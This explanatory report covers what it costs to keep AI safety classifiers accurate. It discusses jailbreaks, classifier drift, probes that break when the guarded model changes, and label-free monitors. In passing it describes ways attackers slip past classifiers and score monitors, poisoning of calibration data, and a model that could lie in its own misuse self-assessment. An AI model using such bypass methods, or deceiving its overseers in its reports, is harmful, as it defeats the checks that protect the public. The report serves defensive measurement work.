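# The cost of keeping AI safety classifiers current, and who can pay it

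## What safety classifiers do and why they go out of date

A safety classifier is an automated system that judges whether a request to an AI model, or the model's reply, is harmful enough to block or flag. Companies that offer AI models use classifiers to keep people from getting help with weapons, cyberattacks and other serious harm. The classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, and it runs during the conversation. When it judges something harmful enough to block, the user gets a refusal or the system sends the request to a weaker model. Anthropic chose the second approach for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how blocked biology questions go to a less capable Claude model.

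People who want help that a classifier blocks look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. It also says that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is probably impossible. A classifier's owner therefore has to pay every year for staff, testing, labelled examples, retraining and computing just to stop its error rates from getting worse. The largest AI companies can afford this, but it is much less clear that a small company or someone who adapts a freely downloadable model can.

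### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier reads the request before the model answers. An output classifier reads the reply, often while the model is still writing it, so the system can stop the reply partway. The system in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used one of each. Anthropic wrote a list of rules on allowed and forbidden content, had Claude generate example requests and replies from the rules, and trained both classifiers on the examples.

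Some replies look harmless unless they are read together with the request that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier built to catch such replies. It checks the request alone, then keeps checking the reply together with the request as the reply is generated. In a bounty programme run by Anthropic, outsiders found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is about half as high, although a rate based on two cases is uncertain.

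A probe is a very small classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activity instead of its text. The model produces that activity anyway, so a probe costs almost nothing to run, but it works only with the model whose activity it was trained on.

All of these differ from training the model itself to refuse, which changes its parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes. Anthropic reported that in an automated test with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, a Claude model with only its refusal training blocked 14%, while the same model with classifiers blocked over 95%. Anthropic generated those prompts itself, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between the two arrangements than of how either would perform against a determined outside attacker.

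Because a classifier is separate from the large model, a company can also retrain the small classifier without touching the large model. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of a classifier that the Chinese firm Sangfor sells, points out that refusal training is expensive to update and leaves no second line of defence once someone gets round it. Laboratories generally use both refusal training and classifiers.

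### From a score to a block

Most classifiers produce a score. The deployer (whoever offers the model to users) picks a threshold *T*, and the system blocks any request or reply whose score reaches *T*. The false negative rate is the share of harmful requests that the classifier lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Improving both rates at once requires a better classifier.

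Because almost all requests are harmless, very small false positive rates still produce many wrong blocks. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1% it blocks 10,000 of them, and at 0.05% it blocks 5,000. Now suppose that 1,000 harmful requests arrive on the same day and the classifier catches 95% of them. The share of blocks that are correct is

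correct blocks ÷ (correct blocks + wrong blocks) = 950 ÷ (950 + 10,000) ≈ 9%.

Halving the false positive rate raises that share to about 16%. Five out of six blocked users would still have asked for nothing harmful.

Real systems operate in this range. Cunningham and colleagues tested their final design on a month of live Claude traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the working system. It flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure includes correct flags, so the false positive rate was at most about 0.05%.

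Deployers set the threshold according to which error they fear more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google DeepMind chose thresholds for probes that detect cyberattack requests, it gave wrongly blocking ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missing an attack. Wrongly blocking harmless security questions that resemble attacks got less weight than either. For Fable 5, Anthropic accepted more false positives, setting its cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these deliberate false positives a safety margin, since a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier stays within this margin and yields nothing dangerous.

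Repairing a classifier can also increase false positives. When researchers at Amazon reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Earlier that month, a company spokesperson had told Fortune (2026) that users might also see more false positives from a different set of Fable 5 safeguards, which limit help with developing frontier AI models, while Anthropic adjusted those classifiers to new threats.

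### Four causes of decay

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) gives two reasons why classifiers fail in use. A classifier applies the policy it learned in training, which may not be the deployer's, and the traffic changes as usage evolves and adversaries adapt. Attackers and ordinary users change for different reasons, so this report treats them separately. It also adds another cause, the replacement of the guarded model. With money, a deployer can repair the damage from a new model or an attack it already knows about within hours or days. Adapting to changes in ordinary use or policy usually takes longer, because the deployer has to wait for examples of the new use or for people to agree on what to allow.

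Adversarial drift is change in the attacks a classifier faces, caused by people adapting to its defences. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018), following earlier work, says that this drift depends on the deployed classifier itself. When a classifier blocks one kind of prompt, attackers move to another, so every repair helps shape the next attack. The loss of protection is easy to overlook because a successful attack looks to the system like an ordinary request that passed and, as Sandoval and Topcu note, the number of blocks does not change. *DriftGuard* (2026), on the moderation of toxic posts, similarly says that overall traffic figures can hide users' shift to coded language or new targets.

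Once someone has found and described an attack, money can buy a defence quickly. At Sangfor, responding to a new threat used to take 40 to 90 hours of manual work. Ming and colleagues automated most of this work, cutting the time to 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human labour. In two months, the automated process dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text, in which the models that wrote the practice examples were weak. The automation does not speed up the discovery of unreported attacks.

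**Ordinary users change what they ask.** In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that most use of Claude had been conversation a year earlier, but that sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks the model carried out as an agent. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) found that use of the Claude app had spread over more kinds of task within three months. These users' requests looked less and less like the examples in an older classifier's training data, even though the users were not trying to evade anything.

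Kramár and colleagues tested the effect of one such change, an increase in prompt length. They trained probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts padded with computer code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). One simple probe wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary short prompts and 13.6% of ordinary long ones. Another kept its false positive rate low but missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 14% in short ones. The long prompts were close to the maximum length Gemini accepts, so the test was severe.

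Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but multiplied the training cost by 22. Redesigned probes did nearly as well when trained only on short prompts, which suggests that a deployer with good researchers can sometimes avoid the extra cost. Either way, the deployer needs realistic samples of the new use, and those may not exist until users have already changed their habits.

**The guarded model changes.** A classifier that reads only text can usually move from one model to the next. A probe, which reads a model's internal activity, may not transfer as well, because that activity can differ in a new model even on identical prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, froze the probes, and swapped in updated versions of public models. The false positive rate at least doubled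 in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. After one update, the probe instead became less sensitive, and the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 74% to 37%.

The probes still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but their scores had shifted and the threshold had not changed. Testing only the ranking would have missed the problem.

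This is the cheapest of the four problems to repair. In all nine comparisons in their first round of tests, Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and recalculating the threshold, with no new labels. But the stored prompts need protection from tampering. When the researchers slipped ten well-chosen harmful prompts into a set of a thousand, the classifier caught less than 2% of harmful requests at the new threshold.

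**The policy changes.** A classifier can go out of date even if its traffic stays the same, because a law, a customer or the deployer can change what it should block. A bank using Sangfor's product found that requests for help with gambling were getting through because the classifier hadn't been trained to detect that kind of harm. Sandoval and Topcu tried adding a rule that a model must not agree to help with a harmful request, even if its reply contains nothing harmful. On one dataset, two classifiers that weren't trained on that rule caught breaches of it about twelve percentage points less often than breaches of the rules they were trained on.

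Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and then spent several weeks narrowing the block. Anthropic says it rewrote the rules, consulted experts inside and outside the company, made new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

A policy-following classifier reads a written policy along with each request, so its rules can be updated without retraining. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of these classifiers. The mid-sized version was 89% accurate on one benchmark and 72% on another, so supplying new rules does not guarantee that the classifier will apply them well. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system whose operators mostly edit its written categories and seldom retrain it. They still test each edit on examples set aside for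 testing, and signals from live traffic cannot change the policy on their own. Someone has to decide what the new rule should be, and a larger computing budget does little to speed up that decision.

### Four kinds of deployer

How much these causes affect a deployer depends on what it can see and what it can change. The four kinds of deployer in the table cover most cases. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A fine-tuner is a person or company that trains an existing model further for its own use.

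| Deployer | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory, which trains and hosts the most capable models | Traffic from many customers, classifier scores, the model's internal activity | The model, the classifier, the threshold and the policy |
| Company building on a laboratory's hosted model | Its own users' requests, the replies, and which requests the laboratory blocked | Its own instructions to the model, any classifier it adds, and what happens after a block |
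| Company running an open-weight model itself | Its own traffic and the internal activity of the model and of any classifier it hosts | The model, the classifier, the threshold, the policy, and the date of any upgrade |
| Small fine-tuner | Its training data and whatever traffic it serves itself | The same things in principle, within the limits of its staff and computing |

A company that uses a hosted model relies on the laboratory to maintain the safety classifier, and the laboratory's mistakes affect the company too. Anthropic's developer guide says that automated checks run on every Fable 5 request and sometimes block harmless technical work. Customers set up the switch to another model themselves, but Anthropic sets the threshold for blocking. If the laboratory retrains its classifier, the company's users may find different requests blocked the next day.

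Running an open-weight model gives a company far more control. Sandoval and Topcu propose a method for correcting a classifier's verdicts that depends on reading its internal activity, which a company can do when it hosts the classifier itself. The company can also retrain the classifier, but this takes specialised processors and may break something that worked before. Because the company sees only its own traffic, it may not have seen an attack that has been spreading elsewhere for a month.

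Every training run by a small fine-tuner replaces the model its safety classifier was protecting. Fine-tuning often leaves a frozen probe stale, according to Shire and Kim's summary of *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026). They also cite evidence that even training on harmless data can weaken a model's own refusals. A fine-tuner may therefore damage both the probe and the refusal training in a single afternoon, with nobody on staff responsible for checking. If it then publishes the new model, other people run it where the fine-tuner can't see, and they can leave out the classifier.

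## How to measure the loss of accuracy over time

To find out whether a classifier is getting worse, a deployer has to test it on attacks that appeared after its training. Live traffic can't show this because nobody has labelled it. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute because their prompts stay the same from year to year, and the classifier's developers may have trained it on them.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten public guard models (safety classifiers that are themselves language models) on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate overall, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points on the new set. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request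 as business or research work, so they may have been harder as well as newer. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points, so a deployer can't tell from a high benchmark score which classifier will stay accurate on new prompts.

Ming and colleagues found a similar gap at Sangfor. They took the classifier the company deployed on 30 March 2026 and tested it on six kinds of threat that had emerged in customers' traffic by June. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that falls with both missed attacks and wrong blocks. The classifier scored between 77 and 94 on six public benchmarks and between 22 and 84 on the new threats. The researchers chose these threats because they had caused trouble, so the scores exaggerate the average decline.

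The classifier also both missed harmful requests and blocked harmless ones. It caught only 43% of harmful requests about gambling. When requests used a new role-play technique, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but blocked 67% of the harmless ones. A deployer that counted only misses would have thought the classifier handled the role-play technique well.

### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured decay over a longer period. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, trained a classifier on the first month, and ran it unchanged on the rest. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

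AI companies rarely release their traffic, so the researchers had to reconstruct when people used each attack. Their main source was JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. They recovered 76 templates from 188 archived copies of the site. Each template had a gap where a user could paste any harmful request. The researchers treated the day a template's net votes peaked as the day it appeared, and estimated the votes on days without an archived copy.

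They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day, 3,000 in total. On average, they chose half in proportion to total votes, assuming that novices use well-known ones. They chose the rest in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, since experienced users follow what is new.

Another 900 jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, a dated collection from Reddit, Discord and other sites. Its labels were unreliable, so the researchers sorted the 2,674 distinct prompts largely by hand and kept about a third. They gave each template its own harmful request so that a classifier couldn't do well by memorising common requests. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a dated log of conversations with a public chatbot, in which they found 54 more jailbreaks.

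The dates are therefore estimates of when an attack was popular. Because each template enters on its best day, attacks appear in the data more suddenly than they probably did in real life. The 3,000 JailbreakChat prompts come from fewer than 80 templates, so one template that fools the classifier can account for many of a month's misses.

Piet and colleagues give several miss rates for the same classifier, depending on the threshold and the period.

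| Share of harmless prompts blocked | Period | Jailbreaks missed without retraining | Jailbreaks missed with weekly retraining on the classifier's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Whole period | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 1% | Last month | 2.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Whole period | 4.2% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | Last month | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The 0.1% rate requires a higher threshold than the 1% rate, and jailbreaks whose scores have dropped over time are the first to fall below it, so the decay looks worse at 0.1%. The 0.1% rate is also closer to what a large service needs.

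The figures without retraining are fairly rough. When the researchers repeated the main experiment ten times, the whole-period results had a margin of about two percentage points. The last-month figures come from a single run.

### Retraining on the classifier's own labels

Self-labelling is a way to retrain a classifier without paying people to label new prompts. People label only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current classifier labels everything that has come in. The researchers treat those labels as correct, add them to the training data, and train a new classifier on all the data so far.

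Retraining the classifier each week on its own labels cut the average miss rate from about 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better. Self-labelling worked because new jailbreaks in this collection mostly resembled older ones, so last week's classifier could usually recognise them. If an attack is unfamiliar enough to fool the classifier, it enters the training data labelled as harmless, and the next round of training reinforces the mistake.

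The method also needs enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, a classifier retrained monthly on its own labels caught 95.6% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 0.3%. At the same rate, a classifier that they never retrained caught 95.5%, and one retrained monthly on correct labels caught 99.8%.

Two attempts to save on computing gave slightly worse results than no retraining. One retrained the classifier on only the half of the data it was least sure about, and the other trained only a small final layer on top of a frozen model. A deployer that economises in these ways could pay for a year of retraining without improving its classifier.

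A classifier's own labels can't be used to measure its loss of accuracy, because it labels the attacks it misses as harmless. The test set needs labels from another source, such as human reviewers or evidence of how the guarded model responded.

### Active monitoring

Piet and colleagues built a second system that relies on the model's replies. It looks for universal jailbreaks, whatever their wording. The system works in three steps:

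1. A moderation tool checks the model's reply to each prompt. If the reply is harmless, the process stops there, which keeps the cost down.
2. A language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it. This worked 95% of the time in tests.
3. The system combines the suspected jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt as a jailbreak.

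The last step removes prompts that produced one harmful reply for some other reason. For example, a long story written to get one particular reply tends to produce the same kind of harm whichever request the system inserts.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies and 81.5% of all attempts, including those the model had refused. It performed worse than the self-labelled classifier, and a 1% false positive rate is too high for automatic blocking or labelling. Piet and colleagues suggest using active monitoring to find possible new attacks for human analysts to check.

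Active monitoring did much better than the self-labelled classifier on attacks unlike those in the collection. The researchers tested both on two families of machine-generated jailbreaks, counting only prompts that drew a harmful reply. Active monitoring caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the self-labelled classifier caught 10% and 14%. The same classifier had missed only 0.3% of familiar jailbreaks, so a miss rate means little unless the deployer also says which attacks it tested.

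The study covers only manually written, single-message universal jailbreaks. It also assumes that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't try to get round it. The people who posted on JailbreakChat in 2023 were trying to beat chatbots' own safety training, and the classifier didn't exist yet. The rise to 5.5% therefore happened without anyone targeting the classifier. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) both report that attackers who adapt to a particular defence usually get past it far more often than tests on a fixed set of attacks suggest.

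### Watching the scores for a change

Labelled tests take time, so a deployer may want an automatic warning between them. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one that needs no labels. It compares the classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample of scores from normal traffic, and calculates

*D* = the largest value of |*F*recent(*s*) − *F*stored(*s*)| over all scores *s*,

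where *F*(*s*) is the share of scores at or below *s*. Suppose 90% of the stored scores are at or below 0.1, but only 60% of the recent ones are. Then *D* is at least 0.3. The system raises an alarm when *D* passes a limit. To set the limit, Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, noted the highest *D* in each, and took the 97th percentile of those values.

The main experiment had 800 runs: four classifiers, five kinds of change, two window sizes and 20 random repeats of each combination. The changes included reworded harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish and real jailbreaks from public collections. Leong counted a run as a success if the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. The monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs (an earlier version of the paper reported 86.6%). Every run eventually produced an alarm, so the failures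 were all false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 prompts.

These results are weak evidence about whether a monitor would detect a small number of attackers in ordinary traffic, because each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When Leong instead mixed the changed prompts into harmless traffic, the monitor caught the change in at least 80% of runs only when those prompts made up about 20% of the traffic. In a simulation, a method that adds up small deviations over time detected a 4% share after about 930 prompts. But 1,000 harmful requests among 10 million harmless ones make up only 0.01% of traffic. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* describes the same problem of attacks diluted by harmless traffic.

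Successful attacks are especially hard to detect this way because the classifier gives them low scores, as it does harmless prompts. Leong streamed 22 prompts that had fooled one classifier, DeBERTa, and the monitor on DeBERTa's scores failed to detect them in 38 of 40 runs.

A second classifier can help find attacks that the first one misses. In another test, Leong took 49 attack prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe and looked for unusually large disagreements between DeBERTa and other classifiers. Text-Moderation disagreed this strongly on 46 of the prompts and Llama Guard on 37. However, the deployer has to pay for the second check, and an attacker with full access to both classifiers may be able to fool both.

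The variety of ordinary traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong set the limit using one kind of harmless prompt and then added general chat, code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

Leong also tested an automatic correction for use after an alarm. The system keeps a set of examples with known labels, gives more weight to those it estimates are closest to the new traffic, and recalculates the cut-off for accepting a label. If it accepts both "harmful" and "harmless", or neither, it leaves the prompt unclassified. The correction is designed so that the accepted labels include the correct one for 90% of prompts.

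For DeBERTa, reworded harmful prompts cut that share to about 40%, and the correction raised it to about 79%. The correction failed on the other three classifiers, Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. With Llama Guard, the share fell by 71.5 percentage points and the correction recovered 1.5 of those points. The system distinguished the old prompts from the new ones perfectly, so it rated every stored example as equally unlike the new traffic and gave them all the same minimum weight. As a result, the reweighting had no effect.

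Simplifying the data before the comparison helped Llama Guard and ShieldGemma recover on real jailbreaks. For Llama Guard, the share rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But Leong didn't measure how often the system gave no decision, so the improvement may have left many cases undecided. A deployer can reasonably run its next labelled test early when the score alarm goes off, but it should check the automatic correction on labelled prompts before letting it change live thresholds.

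### A monthly test

Researchers in network security have long faced the same measuring problem. *DRIFT* (2026) covers software that detects web addresses generated by malware. Its tests train a detector on one year's data and then run it on each later year, up to 2025. Detectors trained on 2023 data started with low error rates but got much worse within a year or two. A deployer can apply the same design to a safety classifier, with months in place of years:

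1. **Keep a dated test set.** Record when and where each attack first appeared and which technique it uses. Keep these prompts out of the training data, along with close copies of them.
2. **Fix the false positive rate.** Take a new sample of harmless requests each month and find the threshold at which the classifier blocks, say, 0.1% of them. Use that threshold to compare months, and also record both error rates at the threshold in live use.
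3. **Add fresh attacks.** Collect attacks that first appeared after the classifier's latest training data. Check which of them actually get harmful help from the guarded model, since those misses matter most.
4. **Test two versions.** Run the current classifier and an old one that never changes. The old one's results show how far attacks have moved, and the current one's show whether the updates are keeping up. Run earlier months' attacks again to make sure that an update hasn't broken anything.
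5. **Set an alarm level in advance.** Decide how many misses will trigger an investigation before seeing the results.

The sample of harmless prompts has to be large. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a classifier blocks about ten of 10,000 harmless prompts, but chance alone can easily put the number anywhere from 4 to 17. With 1,000 prompts, the expected number is one, which is too few to set a threshold. A deployer that uses a probe should also repeat the test whenever it replaces the guarded model, because the change can make the probe less accurate. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) examines this cause of decay.

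The number of attacks limits what a good result can prove. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of catching all *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect result 5% of the time, solve

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended that surgeons who had not seen a particular complication in *n* operations use 3/*n* as the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate. This rule works well when *n* is above 30. If a classifier catches all 300 fresh attacks, the deployer can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 1% (3/300). To show that the rate is below 0.2%, where Piet and colleagues' classifier started, the deployer would need 1,500 attacks without a miss. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000.

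Even this assumes that the attacks are independent. Suppose the 300 prompts use only ten techniques, with 30 harmful requests for each, and the classifier tends to catch either all or none of the prompts that use a given technique. The deployer has then run closer to ten tests than 300. With no misses in ten tests, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. At Sangfor's rate of 15 new threats in two months, a single company may find only seven or eight a month. It should report how many techniques got through as well as how many prompts.

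The number of misses that triggers an investigation depends on how many false alarms the deployer can tolerate. For example, a deployer that accepts a miss rate of 1% might test 300 independent attacks each month and investigate when the classifier misses at least seven.

| True miss rate | Expected misses in 300 attacks | Chance of an alarm that month |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 3% |
| 2% | 6 | 39% |
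| 3% | 9 | 80% |
| 5.5% | 16 or 17 | Over 99% |

This test would almost certainly catch a rise as large as the one in JailbreaksOverTime, but it would probably miss a doubling from 1% to 2% in the first month. Testing more attacks or combining several months' results makes smaller changes easier to detect. The deployer should also investigate any new technique that repeatedly gets through, even if the total stays below seven. For the most serious harms, one attack that works reliably is enough reason to act.

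Some deployers also measure how long an expert needs to get past the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. Between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the two times as about ten minutes and more than seven hours. The testers broke the first model with a public attack that they already knew, and Davies calls the measure "pretty rough". The measured time depends heavily on who does the testing, so comparing one year with the next requires testers of similar skill and the same definition of success.

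## How to find new attacks before they spread

A monthly test and the training data for the next update both need attacks that are newer than the classifier. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive, a company can collect them from public reports, user complaints, its own traffic, bounty programmes that pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find, and hired red teams. Traffic is the one source a company can't buy more of, and while a large service has plenty, a small one has very little.

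### Public reports

People publish jailbreaks on forums, on social media and in research papers, and in 2023 they also posted them on JailbreakChat. An employee can spend a few hours a week reading these sources and add the jailbreaks that work to the test set. Attackers read the same forums, though, so a technique popular enough to notice is already spreading.

Many jailbreaks also stay private. 0DIN runs a bounty programme for weaknesses in generative AI. Its *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 0DIN already held 11 jailbreaks for Fable 5 when one researcher's way round the model's safeguards became international news in June 2026. 0DIN has a commercial interest in that number, and the number doesn't show how much harm any of the 11 could do. Still, anyone who relied on public reports that week would have known about only one jailbreak.

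### User complaints

Users mostly complain when a classifier blocks harmless requests. When Fable 5 came out, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the system switched to a weaker model, though the same question later got a normal answer (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Such complaints give a company free examples of harmless requests that its classifier gets wrong. Someone still has to check the complaints, since an attacker can also complain about a block.

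Complaints reveal very few missed attacks, because a person whose jailbreak worked has no reason to complain. The exceptions come from victims, such as a customer who finds that a thief has been using their account. A company that judged its classifier by complaints alone would hear mostly about wrongly blocked requests, so it would keep loosening the classifier.

### The company's own traffic

Suppose 1 request in 100,000 is an attack, and a new method accounts for 1% of attacks. The method then appears once in every 10 million requests. Suppose also that an analyst needs ten examples to recognise it as new.

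| Requests a month | Attacks a month | Uses of the new method | Time to collect ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 100 a month | 3 days |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 10 a month | 1 month |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in ten months | More than 8 years |

The smallest service has about a 30% chance of not seeing the method at all in a year, in which case even the best analysts would have no examples to study.

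Attackers probably favor some services over others, although the table treats them as evenly spread. A small company whose product suits fraudsters may see far more attacks than its size suggests. Attackers don't use only the most powerful models, either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps and systems for monitoring dissidents. Almost all of them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Only one involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model by training another on its output. Fable 5 was available for less than three months of that period, so the lack of other cases is weak evidence that its safeguards kept attackers away.

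Traffic helps only if the company records and reviews it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off in a system contractors used to give feedback on Anthropic's models. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) traces this to a setting meant for internal testing. The setting turned off both blocking and the classifier's logs, so nobody saw the warnings that would have revealed the mistake. About 50,000 people used the system.

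Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could search them afterwards. Claude Sonnet 5 scanned them, and staff read 62 conversations it had flagged as high-risk that did not come from red teaming. They found no case where a model gave an attacker usable help.

### Self-assessment

Reading a billion conversations with a second large model would be expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Anthropic has used since June. After Claude replies, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then writes whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence reason.

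The method takes little compute because it reuses stored results. To write each new token, a language model uses the results of calculations on all the earlier tokens. The system stores these results in memory, in the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to repeat the calculations. A separate classifier can't use Claude's cache, so it has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

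For a conversation of 20,000 tokens, with an instruction of 50 tokens and an assessment of 30, a separate classifier has to process more than 20,000 tokens, while Claude has only 80 new ones to process. Each token takes more computation on a large model, but even if it took 50 times as much, 80 tokens would take a fifth as much as 20,000. An article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), reports a measured increase in computation of less than 2% on live traffic.

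At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they leave out any misuse that both systems missed. Claude also learned the task from assessments written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and probably picked up some of its blind spots.

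According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested the method on models of four sizes, and the share of violations caught at a 1% false positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest. A company that runs a small open-weight model would therefore catch far fewer violations with the method than Anthropic does. In another experiment, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data. Claude still caught 80% to 90% or more of the fraud, which suggests that it can spot kinds of misuse it wasn't trained to look for.

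Even for monitoring, a 1% false positive rate creates a lot of work. If we count each request as a conversation, self-assessment at the service with a billion requests a month would flag about 7,800 of the 10,000 attacks and 10 million harmless conversations, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct.

Anthropic looks for accounts that collect many flags. Every night its system groups the flags by organisation and sends any account with several serious ones in a day to the safety team. Anthropic found a single customer responsible for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse this way. In September it found a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. This method would probably miss an attacker who makes one careful request from a new account.

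The method also works poorly for blocking attacks in real time. In Anthropic's tests, it cut attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because an attacker who sees a block can reword the request and try again. Attackers learn nothing from a check that runs silently after the reply.

If a prompt has persuaded Claude that a harmful request is legitimate, it may also mislead Claude's assessment of the conversation, because the prompt is still there when Claude reviews it. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small separate classifier understands less but has not been through whatever persuaded the main model. Self-assessment relies on the instruction to reflect to undo that persuasion.

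Self-assessment evidently works some of the time, since Zhang and colleagues report that it revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. Before relying on it alone, a company would need to know how often it fails on conversations in which a jailbreak has already worked, and nobody has published that figure. A model that set out to deceive its developers could also lie in its assessment. O'Shei expects companies to keep an independent check as well, and using both seems right because self-assessment costs so little. A company could also pass the most suspicious prompts to active monitoring, to see whether they unlock other kinds of harm.

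### Bounty programmes

A bounty programme lets a company have hundreds of people look for attacks and pay only those who succeed. In 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to get past its classifiers in a test with eight levels. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level with different jailbreaks and $20,000 to the first to do it with one universal jailbreak.

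Four teams passed all eight levels and received $55,000 between them. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a nearly universal jailbreak, and two used several different ones. The prizes averaged 18 cents per chat, or about $160 per participant, though most participants earned nothing. Those figures exclude computing, the platform's fee and the time Anthropic's staff spent judging entries.

Top prizes for finding attacks are modest. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2024. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* announced another round to test classifiers the company had not yet released. The maximum was $25,000, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Bug Bounty for AI Safety Defenses*, and only invited researchers could enter. OpenAI offered $25,000 the same year for the first universal jailbreak that got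 ChatGPT agent to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions on biology and chemistry.

A company that tests its classifiers before release can fix a weakness before any attacker can use it. But participants in a bounty program attack the questions the company has set, so a bounty on biological weapons will reveal little about fraud. A bounty also misses anyone who would rather use or sell a jailbreak than report it.

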